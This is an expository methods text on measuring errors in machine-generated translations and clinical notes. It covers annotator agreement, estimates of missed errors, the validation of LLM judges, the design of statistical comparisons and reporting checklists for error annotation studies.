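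Annotators can reach a high alpha without careful annotation when bad translations are easy to recognise. For English to Egyptian Arabic, agreement between people on ESA scores was above 0.90 because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the annotators gave these zero, as instructed. They only had to recognise the wrong variety of Arabic. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores.

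Gemini's scores agreed with people's scores significantly better than people's scores agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in seven. Twenty of those 25 pairs didn't include English, and people agreed particularly poorly on such pairs, so the result doesn't make Gemini the better judge. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, human agreement was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed much better with one set of human scores than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues took this as a sign that one set was faulty. A third expert should read some of the texts before the evaluator discards either set, because Gemini may share one annotator's mistakes.

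### Whether low agreement makes the method unreliable

If two professionals share only about half of their marks, the results may reflect the annotators more than the texts. This is a serious objection when the evaluator wants a verdict on one text. A publisher that rejects a translation because of one annotator's marks might have accepted it if someone else had annotated it.

Overlooked errors explain some of the disagreement between annotators, but not all of it. They are often given as the main cause, ahead of different standards, and the second passes in *MQM Re-Annotation* support this, since people who reviewed a colleague's marks added more than twice as many as they deleted. But after both sets of English-to-German annotations had a second pass, character F1 between them rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. Some of the remaining disagreement is about where a highlight should begin, and some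 is about what counts as an error.

Hegselmann and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their two annotators discussed every difference. In the LLM-written summaries, the annotators accepted 67 hallucinations that both had found and 47 that only one had found, and they dropped 60 marks. In 100 summaries written by doctors, they accepted 131 hallucinations that only one annotator had found and dropped 80 marks. Missed errors and mistaken marks were therefore both common, but missed errors outnumbered mistaken marks only in the doctors' summaries.

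The other reply is that averages over many texts can rank systems even if the marks on any one text are unreliable. Suppose differences between annotators typically move a text's score by 5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Over 400 texts, these differences would typically move the average by 5 ÷ √400 = 0.25 points.

Song and colleagues found low agreement on which of two Chinese-to-English translations was better, with an alpha of about 0.22 to 0.25. Yet the same system came out ahead under ordinary MQM, side-by-side MQM and a simple choice between translations in each of five pairs, which the researchers had chosen because the systems were similar in quality. But some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the same people did all three tasks, so any preference they shared would have affected all three results.

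Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. If none of them notices when a note omits an allergy, checking 1,000 more notes won't reveal the omissions. Low agreement is therefore more tolerable when the goal is to rank systems than when it is to estimate how many errors a system makes or decide whether one note is safe.

Clearer tasks can improve agreement. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the clinicians judged whether each sentence in the source was important and whether the summary covered it. Important sentences that the summary didn't cover counted as omissions. F1 for omissions was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for notes of consultations. Both figures are much higher than those for omissions in WMT's translations, but the texts and tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the sentence-by-sentence method.

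### Estimating the errors that both annotators missed

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gave a way to estimate how many misprints two proofreaders both missed. Suppose one annotator finds 12 errors in a batch of notes, another finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors. The second annotator found 6 of the first annotator's 12, or half. If the second annotator finds half of all errors, the 10 they found are half of about 20, which leaves about 4 that neither annotator found.

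> **Estimated total** = errors found by the first annotator × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Biologists estimate wild animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the annotators work independently and that every error is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to be entirely true. Two doctors with the same training, or two annotators who start from the same program's marks, tend to find the same errors. This overlap makes them look more thorough than they are, so the estimate of missed errors is too low.

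Differences between errors have the same effect. Most annotators will notice a garbled sentence, but few will notice a plausible wrong dose. Suppose the notes in the example actually contain 40 errors, 10 easy and 30 hard:

| | Actual errors | First annotator finds | Second annotator finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hard | 30 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6.0 |

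The totals are still 12, 10 and 6, so the formula still gives 20, half the true number. Nearly all the shared errors are easy ones, which makes the annotators seem likely to find any error. Estimating each kind of error separately would give the right answer here, but in practice the annotators might share no hard errors, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested more advanced versions of this formula on software requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had read separately. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With four or five, methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. The same accuracy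 can't be assumed for clinical notes or translations without testing, but the study is a good reason to treat an estimate from two annotators as a minimum.

The estimated total can be unstable, even when treated as a minimum. In *CARE*, one clinician marked 12 hallucinations and another marked 6, with 4 in common. Together they found 14 different ones, and the formula gives a total of 18. With 3 in common it would give 24, and with 5 about 14. Pooling many texts is better than estimating the missed errors in a single note.

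Mistaken marks raise the estimate instead, because two people seldom make the same mistake. Hegselmann and colleagues' two annotators marked 123 and 118 hallucinations in the LLM-written summaries, including 67 that both found and later accepted. If those 67 were the only marks they shared at first, the formula gives a total of about 217. Removing the marks they dropped after discussion leaves 80 and 101, and the formula then gives about 121. Evaluators should therefore remove mistaken marks before making the estimate, but keep a record of who found each error when working alone.

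Researchers can also plant errors in the text and measure what share of them the annotators find. But Briand and colleagues cite a warning from software testing that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, so this method too can overestimate how thorough annotators are.

### Keeping all marks, shared marks or agreed marks

When annotators disagree, the evaluator has to decide which marks to count. In the example with 12 and 10 errors, keeping every mark gives 16 errors and keeping only shared ones gives 6. Discussion would give a number in between. The figures from Hegselmann and colleagues show how much the choice can matter in a real study:

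| Rule | Hallucinations in 100 LLM-written summaries | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only those that both annotators found | 67 | Loses real errors that one annotator missed |
| Settle differences by discussion | 114 | The more confident annotator may prevail |
| Keep every mark | Up to 174 | Includes mistaken marks |

The same annotations could therefore support a rate of either 0.67 or 1.74 hallucinations per summary. A company that reports only the errors that annotators agreed on will look better than a competitor that reports every error marked, even if their systems are equally good.

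Whether to keep a mark made by only one annotator depends on how often annotators are wrong and how common errors are. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether hospital cases involved harm from medical care. A statistical model estimated that about 46% of the cases did, and that an average reviewer recognised 64% of those and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. If two such reviewers judged a case independently and both flagged it, there would be about a 92% chance that it involved harm. If only one flagged it, the chance would be about 59%, so keeping only shared judgements would discard many cases of real harm.

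If only 5% of the cases were real, the same reviewers would be right about 43% of the time when both flagged a case, and about 8% of the time when only one did. So agreement between two people is weak evidence of a rare error unless they seldom raise false alarms. Annotators who have to quote the source for each mark will probably raise fewer false alarms, and a colleague can check the quotation quickly.

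Scoring each annotator's marks separately and averaging the scores, as MQM does, is usually enough to rank systems. An editor repairing a text should see every mark, because rejecting a mistaken one takes little time and an error the editor isn't shown stays in the text. For an error rate or a decision about safety, discussion between the annotators seems worth the time, with a third expert deciding what they can't settle. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guideline for reporting such studies, gives a similar example in which two reviewers read each patient record separately and met to compare their findings, and a physician then made the final decision.

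Annotators can't recover an error through discussion if neither of them marked it, so the estimate of missed errors is still useful afterwards. Evaluators should save the original marks before discussion begins, because both the estimate and the agreement figures depend on what each annotator found alone.

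## Letting language models mark the errors

Having two experts mark every text is expensive, so some evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts or marks errors in place of a person. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that marking 1,000 short texts costs about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. In published studies, the quality of LLM judges' marks ranges from very poor to better than an expert's, partly because the studies measured different things.

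### How a model returns error spans

The model gets what a human annotator would get: the source, the output, the categories and the guidelines. The prompt also fixes the form of the answer. Kasner and colleagues asked for a list in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and used a setting that prevents any other kind of answer. Each entry contains a reason, the exact words that are wrong and a category. The reason comes first, so that the model writes its explanation before it picks the words. For the invented Note B, whose patient had said three weeks, one entry might be:

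```
{"reason": "The patient said three weeks.",
 "text": "about a month",
 "category": "Incorrect statement"}
```

Detailed guidelines help language models mark errors. When Kasner and colleagues left them out, F1 against their own marks fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five worked examples improved Llama's marking but worsened DeepSeek's, so Kasner and colleagues advise against examples. Popov and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered. Without any, GPT-5.2's F1 against translators' marks was 39.3%. It rose to 44.8% with two examples from their translators' discussions, chosen to cover most categories and severities, but fell to 37.0% with examples from WMT's annotations.

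The model is prompted for words rather than positions because language models process text in chunks of several characters and are unreliable at counting characters. A program then searches the evaluated text for those words, and it can mark the wrong place if they occur more than once. If a note lists two medicines at 5 mg and the model returns only "5 mg", the mark may land on the wrong medicine. In *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), about 86% of the strings that one model returned occurred only once in the translation. The researchers placed each of the others where it best fitted the human marks. This favours the model and can't be done without human marks.

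Better solutions make each mark unambiguous from the start. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add neighbouring words until the string occurs only once. Another system has the model insert numbered tags around each error in the text, with an empty pair marking an omission. The program should also reject any string that doesn't appear in the output and ask the model again. Thellmann and colleagues counted marks without a valid position as wrong under their main measure, so a formatting fault could look like poor judgement.

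### Marking too much and missing small errors

Some models mark far too many errors. Popov and colleagues gave every model they tested the same prompt and examples, but DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 12 errors per segment, while a professional translator marked about five. Only 17% of the model's marks matched a translator's. Kasner and colleagues saw models mark rounded figures as misleading and report wind speeds as missing when the data contained them. GPT-4o sometimes marked a correct passage as an error and explained that the passage agreed with the data. Clearer rules should stop models from marking rounded figures, and an evaluator can find mistakes like GPT-4o's by reading the explanations.

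Models also miss errors, especially minor ones, as the figures from Almaghout and colleagues showed. In the study by Popov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 75% of the errors that translators had marked as serious but only 52% of all the errors they had marked. Excluding the marks that the model had put in the two mildest of five levels lowered its share of serious errors found from 75% to 61%, because it had rated some of them as minor. The same exclusion lowered the translators' share from 65% to 54%. An evaluator who discards a judge's mildest marks to save time will therefore lose some serious errors too.

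### Checking the human marks as well

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with people on three tasks:

- **Texts written from data.** Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, using six categories.
- **Translations.** Professional translators had marked major and minor errors in 2,854 translations from English into nine languages, for WMT's 2024 competition.
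- **Propaganda.** Experts had marked 18 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, in 100 news articles.

On the texts written from data, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 in most cases agreed with the crowdworkers as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On propaganda, the best model agreed with the experts about half as well as two experts agreed with each other. It scored 0.16 and they scored 0.31 on gamma, a measure that compares the position and category of annotations and corrects for chance. Propaganda had three times as many categories, so the gap may reflect the harder task as well as the better annotators.

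The researchers then checked 216 of the models' marks from the data and propaganda tasks, without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% correct. The correct marks overlapped surprisingly little with the human ones, at 51% by characters and 24% if the category also had to match. So the researchers also checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks on the data task, and judged only 45.3% correct.

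Of the 108 human marks, 49 were correct, 4 were partly correct and 17 were in the wrong category, so about two-thirds pointed at a real problem. Another 31 were wrong, and the reviewers couldn't decide on 7. Each mark had only one reviewer, and the models' 49.5% includes a task that the human sample left out, so it is only roughly comparable with the human figure. The annotators were also screened crowdworkers, and experts might have done better. But an evaluator who tests a judge against marks of this quality will count many of the judge's correct marks as false alarms and reward it for repeating people's mistakes.

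### From 13% to expert level

Two later results seem to contradict each other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that automatic systems fail to locate errors. In October 2026, Popov and colleagues reported that their judge, ORBIT, found errors as well as professional translators did. In ORBIT's strongest version, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark errors in the translation, and Claude merges the three reports. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) reported results between these two.

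| Study | Texts | Best model | What F1 counts | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues, November 2025 | 16 language pairs | Gemma 3 27B, trained for the task | Shared characters | 13.5% | 47.5% |
| Perrella and colleagues, March 2026 | English to German, 2022 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Matched errors, with partial credit | 31.1% | 41.3%, 43.6% |
| Perrella and colleagues, March 2026 | Chinese to English, 2023 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Matched errors, with partial credit | 40.0% | 39.8%, 42.1% |
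| Thellmann and colleagues, May 2026 | Test questions in nine languages | GPT-5.2 | Shared characters | 48% | Not measured |
| Popov and colleagues, October 2026 | English to Russian | Three models, merged | Errors that overlap at all | 52.1% | 45.5% |

WMT's human average of 47.5% is unreliable. Perrella and colleagues warn that the same person may have marked some translations twice, which would inflate it. The 14 language-pair figures published with it average only 40% and range from 12% for English to Japanese to 93% for English to Maasai, where annotators often marked whole segments as wrong. English to Egyptian Arabic, where many translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic, reached 78%. Without the Maasai and Egyptian Arabic pairs, people average about 32%, still about three times the best competition entry's average of about 10%.

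The low scores are partly due to the human marks used as the answer key. For most language pairs, WMT used ESA, whose annotators tend to mark few errors, so a judge loses points for marking real errors that they missed. Popov and colleagues tried ORBIT on samples from three of those pairs. For English to Italian, it found 70% of the errors in the key, but only 10.5% of the errors it marked were in the key. Its F1 was between 16% and 30% on the three samples, compared with 17% to 27% for a second human annotator. On two samples with the more thorough MQM marks, ORBIT scored 40% and 50%, higher than a second annotator on both.

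How errors are counted matters as much. Suppose a translation contains one wrong passage of 100 characters and four wrong words of 5 characters each. A judge that finds only the passage finds 83% of the wrong characters but only 20% of the errors. Perrella and colleagues argue that each error should count equally, whatever its length, because that is how MQM and ESA annotators work.

ORBIT's main score counts each error once, but it accepts any overlap as a match, even a single character. Perrella and colleagues showed that a judge can raise such a score just by marking longer spans, and they prefer partial credit. If a judge marks "about a month" (13 characters) and an expert marks only "a month" (7), the judge gets 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54 for precision and full credit for recall. Under this rule, the translators' F1 in the ORBIT study falls from 45.5% to about 40%. ORBIT's simpler versions, which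 use one model each, fall from 47–49% to 35–40%. These versions detect errors about as well as a translator does, but mark too many words around them.

Averaging per-text F1 scores can also mislead, because a judge that marks nothing gets a perfect score on every error-free text. One system that found only 6% of the errors ranked first of 13 by this method, but last when Perrella and colleagues pooled all the texts. Pooling with partial credit is safer.

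Newer models probably account for some of the difference between 2025 and 2026, but no study has run ORBIT and the 2025 entries on the same texts with the same scoring. ORBIT's developers also chose its prompt, examples and models by comparing results on the same 600 translations used for its reported scores, so it may score lower on new texts. The merged version costs about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, which is a twenty-eighth of the price of one pass by translators, although the paper's summary gives roughly a twentieth. The GPT-5.4 version alone costs $85.

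ORBIT's result also provides almost no evidence about omissions, because the translators marked fewer than ten across all 600 translations. That is a serious gap for consultation notes, where omissions are often the most common error.

### Ranking systems without finding every error

A judge can miss many errors and still rank systems correctly. If three systems make 10, 20 and 40 errors per 100 texts and the judge finds half of each system's errors, it counts 5, 10 and 20. This gives the correct ranking even though half the errors are unmarked.

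In August 2026, Song and colleagues reported an encouraging result for texts written from structured data. They had GPT-5.1 mark error spans and sort them into four types. To check its marking, three people marked errors in 240 texts, which four systems had written from 60 inputs, 12 in each of five subject areas. The systems' error levels according to GPT-5.1 correlated above 0.90 with their error levels according to people.

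The study compared only four systems, and some had very different error rates. On ice hockey, GPT-5.1 counted about 1.4 errors per report for a small model without special training and 0.03 for the best small model trained on a larger model's texts. Almost any careful judge would rank those two correctly. The researchers also used GPT-5.1's own marks to select the 60 inputs, so that every error type would appear. The sample may therefore include too few texts whose only errors GPT-5.1 had missed. The study supports using GPT-5.1 to tell good systems from bad ones on these tasks, but not to find every error or rank two systems of similar quality.

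Finding more errors doesn't guarantee better ranking. ORBIT's merged version found more errors than a translator, but picked the better of two translations in only 69% of cases, compared with 75% for the translator. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found fewer errors than the merged version but also reached 75%. Showing the model both translations at once improved or preserved its ranking but not its error detection.

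### Reiter's prediction two years later

In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* (2024), Reiter argued that LLM judges could replace most ratings by crowdworkers and students, but only some annotation by experts and no tests of real-world effects. Reiter doubted that a model could have found the problems legal experts marked in LLM-written legal texts. In Reiter's view, a model can take over error marking only once experts have used the protocol themselves and know what kinds of error to expect.

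The first part of Reiter's prediction has held up and now looks cautious, since Kasner and colleagues found that models could match screened crowdworkers at marking errors too. The second part, that expert marking would be much harder to replace, needs revising for translation, because ORBIT detected more of the errors than a professional did in English-to-Russian translations.

But ORBIT also supports Reiter's condition. It uses a protocol that translators had already worked with, and its examples come from translators who discussed their differences. GPT-5.2 did clearly worse without this groundwork. None of these studies tested legal or medical texts, where a judge needs different knowledge and the dangerous errors are often omissions. Reiter's advice to begin with experts still seems right for such texts.

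### Validating a judge before relying on it

Kasner and colleagues recommend checking a judge against a sample that experts have marked. A full check could run like this:

1. **Decide what the judge is for.** Ranking systems, estimating an error rate and finding errors to repair need different tests. The evaluator should write down the lowest acceptable result before seeing any.
2. **Draw a random sample** of the texts that the judge will mark, from every system and every kind of text, without using the judge's marks to choose them.
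3. **Have two experts mark the sample separately,** without seeing the judge's marks, and then settle their differences. Their original marks show how well two experts agree.
4. **Split the sample.** The evaluator uses one part to improve the prompt and pick examples, then fixes the prompt and the model version and runs the judge once on the other part.
5. **Calculate precision and recall** for each severity and important category, with omissions separate. The same calculation for one expert's original marks against the other's gives a fair comparison.
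6. **Have an expert review the judge's unmatched marks,** mixed with some of the experts' own so that the reviewer can't tell them apart.
7. **Compare recall between systems.** If the judge finds 70% of one system's errors and 40% of another's, it will rank them wrongly.

The review in step 6 can raise both precision and recall. Suppose the experts agreed on 100 errors and the judge made 80 marks, of which 60 match. Precision is 60 ÷ 80 = 75% and recall is 60 ÷ 100 = 60%. If the reviewer accepts 10 of the other 20 marks as real errors, precision rises to 70 ÷ 80 = 88% and recall to 70 ÷ 110 = 64%.

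Testing how well a judge catches serious errors takes a larger sample. If a judge finds 18 of 20, its measured rate is 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Twenty serious errors are too few if the judge will decide which discharge summaries a doctor reads before they go out.

At Popov and colleagues' prices, two translators marking 200 segments would cost about $2,000, more than ORBIT charges for 10,000. The check is worth that price if the judge will mark thousands of texts, but with only a few hundred, it makes more sense to have the experts mark them all. Evaluators should repeat a smaller check whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of text changes, because companies can update a model without announcing it. A judge that can't replace the experts may still be useful for a first pass that they correct.

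## Comparing systems and reporting the study

Evaluators usually want to know whether a system makes fewer errors than another system, or than a person doing the same job. A lower average error count can come from a better system, easier texts, a lenient annotator or chance. Good planning makes the last three explanations less likely, and a full report lets readers judge whether they still apply.

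### The same inputs for every system and for a person

Every system should work from the same inputs, unlike Thomson and Reiter's basketball systems, which described different games. The evaluator should draw the inputs at random from the kind of material the systems will handle, and fix the list before running any of them. If a system can produce different outputs from the same input, the evaluator should keep the first one, because choosing the best of several would make the system look better than it usually is.

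A person should also write a text for each input. The LLM's 2.91 errors per discharge summary at UCSF would be hard to interpret without the physicians' 1.82. The writer should have the same information as the systems. Physicians at UCSF may have known things about their patients that were not in the notes, and a reviewer who checked their summaries against the notes could have mistaken those details for hallucinations.

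### Which annotator marks which text

Freitag and colleagues found that some annotators are much stricter than others. If the strictest annotator marks most of one system's texts, that system will look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to have the same annotator mark every system's text for a given input, in random order. This also saves time, since a doctor has to listen to each consultation only once.

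In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested how a study's design affects whether its system rankings replicate. They collected MQM annotations of English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations from 13 professional translators, with three marking each document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the annotations, and checked how often two studies with the same design agreed. Two studies agreed only if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first pointed the same way in the second.

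For English to German, having one annotator mark all the translations of a document roughly doubled the share of studies whose system rankings matched, compared with assigning texts without restriction. Giving each annotator equal numbers of texts from every system, but from different documents, helped less. A consistent ranking can still be wrong if the annotators share a preference.

Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all annotators an equal share of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made the English-to-German rankings more stable and the English-to-Chinese rankings less stable. They attribute this to an unusual pattern among the Chinese annotators, who disagreed more than the German annotators about single documents but agreed more about the overall ranking. Equal shares still seem the safer choice, because they limit how much one person's habits can affect the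 result.

Analysts can also adjust the scores afterwards by subtracting each annotator's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores. This helped most when the texts had been poorly distributed among annotators, so Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly. Adjusted scores no longer show how many errors a reader will encounter, so evaluators who use them should also report the original error counts.

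### One annotator per text or several

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can have one annotator mark 200 texts or two annotators mark the same 100. Riley and colleagues found that rankings were more stable when each text was marked once than when half as many texts were each marked twice.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, give nearly the opposite advice, that evaluators should consider having more people judge each item. They based this advice on simulated comparisons between two models, for which they calculated p-values using collections of safety and toxicity ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In one collection, 123 people had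 each rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 if the analysis ignored that each person had rated many conversations, and 0.045 if it took this into account. In another collection, reaching significance took two to five times as many ratings once the analysis kept each group of raters together.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Whether a comment is offensive depends heavily on who is asked, while professional translators with detailed rules have less room to differ. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how unstable a ranking can become when taste matters. Three people rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third overall, but first when one rater was excluded and last when another was. Making the ranking reliable by the usual standard would have taken 27 raters with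 the same sentences, and with only three raters, no number of extra sentences would have been enough.

None of these studies tested error annotation in medicine. To rank systems, it seems reasonable to divide the texts among at least five or six experts, with one expert marking each text and a second independently marking about a fifth of them to measure agreement and estimate missed errors. If the error rate will be used to decide whether a product is safe, two experts should mark every text. In either case, analysts can recalculate the ranking leaving out one annotator at a time. If the top-ranked system changes, the study hasn't established which system is better.

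### Testing whole documents

Errors in the same document are often connected. Suppose two systems translate eight manuals, and System A gets one technical term wrong throughout the last manual:

| Errors in manual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The two systems made eight errors each on the first seven manuals, and the whole difference in their totals, 24 to 9, comes from one term. If analysts ignore this and treat the 33 errors as independent events, like coin tosses, the split has a p-value of about 0.01 and System B looks clearly better.

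A permutation test that keeps each document whole avoids this mistake:

1. For each document, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' error counts.
2. Add up the counts again and note the difference between the totals.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

For the eight manuals, the p-value is 0.69, so the data give no reason to think that either system is generally better. Riley and colleagues used this kind of test with 500 random rearrangements, always swapping all the segments of a document together.

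In a similar way, analysts can calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. They draw a random sample of eight manuals from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference in errors. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. About a third of the samples will leave out the eighth manual, so the interval will be very wide. An interval is more useful than a p-value alone because it shows whether "no significant difference" means that the systems are nearly equal or that the study was too small to tell.

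Comparing many systems also makes false differences more likely. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and at the 5% significance level about two of those pairs would appear to differ even if all ten systems were equally good. The evaluator should name the most important comparison in advance and use a stricter threshold for the others.

### How many texts to annotate

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For error counts, a rough formula gives the number of texts needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

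> **Texts per system** = 7.84 × (average A + average B) ÷ (average A − average B)²

Detecting a difference between averages of 2.0 and 1.5 errors per text requires 7.84 × (2.0 + 1.5) ÷ (2.0 − 1.5)² = 110 texts per system, where 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula assumes that error counts follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if errors fell at random and every text were equally likely to contain them. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) then equals the average.

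Real counts vary more, because some inputs are harder than others. The LLM summaries at UCSF averaged 2.91 errors with a standard deviation of 2.54, so the variance was 2.54² = 6.45, about 2.2 times the average. Multiplying 110 by 2.2 gives about 240 texts per system.

Using the same inputs for both systems reduces the number of inputs needed. A long, confusing consultation tends to produce more errors in both notes, and comparing the two notes removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty. If the two systems' error counts have a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs about 70% as many inputs, or 170. With a correlation of 0.5, about 120 are enough.

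| Errors per text to tell apart | Poisson counts | Variance 2.2 times the average | Same, with shared inputs (correlation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 24 | 52 | 36 |
| 2.0 and 1.5 | 110 | 240 | 170 |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 750 | 1,600 | 1,100 |

The number of texts needed rises quickly as the difference between systems shrinks. An evaluator with 170 consultations shouldn't expect to distinguish a system that makes 2.0 errors per note from one that makes 1.8. The evaluator can estimate the variance and correlation from a pilot, but with 30 inputs both estimates will be rough, so it is wise to add a margin to the sample size. The figures also leave out lasting differences between annotators, which more texts can't average out.

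A power calculation has to match the research question. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) followed good practice by setting its sample size in advance for a study of agreement. Its 200 dialogues, with five raters each, were enough to detect even very weak agreement, but they may not be enough to tell two systems apart. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, reports a power of only 0.33 for comparing its two best automatic metrics. With that power, a study would miss a real difference of the expected size two times out of three. Reporting the figure lets readers treat a finding of no difference with suitable caution.

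### Rare but serious errors

Averages give little information about rare errors. If experts find no serious errors in 300 texts, the true rate could still be about 1%. In general, when they find none, dividing 3 by the number of texts gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level.

Reiter argues that a medical system which produces harmful output in 0.1% of cases is unacceptable. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 texts without a serious error if annotators caught every such error, and about 6,000 if they caught only half. Distinguishing a system with a 2% serious error rate from one with a 1% rate takes about 2,300 texts per system if the systems are given different inputs.

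Few evaluators can pay experts to read that much, but they can concentrate on situations where a particular error can happen. Suppose one consultation in ten mentions an allergy. Experts check 300 notes from such consultations, looking only for a missing or wrong allergy, and find none. The error then probably occurs in fewer than 1% of those notes and fewer than 0.1% of all notes. This result does not cover other dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose, which need their own samples. Reiter expects that evaluators will also have to monitor systems in real use to find dangers that nobody has thought of.

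### What published studies leave out

Readers can check few of these decisions in most published studies. For their June 2026 survey, Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each of 284 papers. The median paper reported 7. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since not every detail applies to every study, but only five papers reported more than 13.

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
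|---|---|
| What the annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | About 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Sample size based on a power calculation | 0% |

The real situation is probably worse, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information about a detail, however brief. But they looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper and left out translation, where error annotation is most common. The figures therefore describe human evaluation in general and may not hold for error annotation.

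If the report of an error annotation study omits the annotators' instructions, readers can't tell whether a repeated mistake was counted once or ten times. The same omission does less harm in a rating study, where readers can at least guess what "fluency from 1 to 5" means.

### Mistakes in running the study

Studies can also have flaws that no reader could see. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports that researchers who set out to repeat published experiments found flaws in every one they had selected. Some of the original researchers had shown annotators the wrong systems' output, some had excluded participants without a rule, and some had published numbers that didn't match their data.

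Even careful researchers make such slips. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as an example for others to follow, but it gives their annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%.

Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, argue that researchers could avoid many mistakes by automating as much of the process as is practical, since copying and sorting files by hand is a common cause. It is also worth doing a dry run before the annotators start. The evaluator can add made-up marks to a few texts, run the whole analysis, and check that the scores match a calculation by hand. This can reveal problems such as swapped system names or dropped omissions when they are easiest to fix.

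Researchers can also protect the study by preregistering it, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions they can settle beforehand, including how they will select the outputs, what training the evaluators will get and how much statistical power the sample has. Preregistration makes it harder to drop an inconvenient annotator or choose new severity weights after seeing the results.

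Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, provide a form for this purpose, called the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Researchers fill it in online before the study, update it afterwards if something had to change, and attach it to the paper. It has five parts:

- where to find the paper and the study's materials
- what the systems take in and produce
- how the researchers chose the texts and evaluators, and how they ran the experiment
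- what quality the evaluators judged, how they judged it, and how well they agreed with each other and with themselves
- ethics and personal data

The form also covers details that researchers might prefer to leave out, such as whether they knew the evaluators or took part themselves. Belz and Thomson admit that filling it in takes time, especially at first.

HEDS suits ratings better than error annotation. It has separate questions about the size, values and appearance of a rating scale, but none about error categories, severity levels or how long the annotators took. Researchers can fit most of this information into the boxes for describing the task and the calculation of scores, but they have to remember to include it.

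### A checklist for error annotation

The checklist below adds what HEDS leaves out. The last column shows example entries for an invented study that compares two note-writing systems with doctors. The evaluators needed at least 170 consultations, as calculated above, and added ten as a margin.

| Item | What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Origin, selection and number | 180 mock consultations, a random sample from 600 that neither developer had seen |
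| Texts to mark | Versions, settings and human comparison | First note from System A (version 3.1) and System B (version 2.0), plus the consulting doctor's own note |
| Scheme | Categories, full definitions, and what annotators checked against | Incorrect statement, hallucination, omission, other; checked against the recording; full guidelines in the appendix |
| Severity rules | Definition of each level, any weights, and when the evaluators chose them | Critical: could change treatment. Major: gives a wrong picture of the case. Minor: neither. No weighted score |
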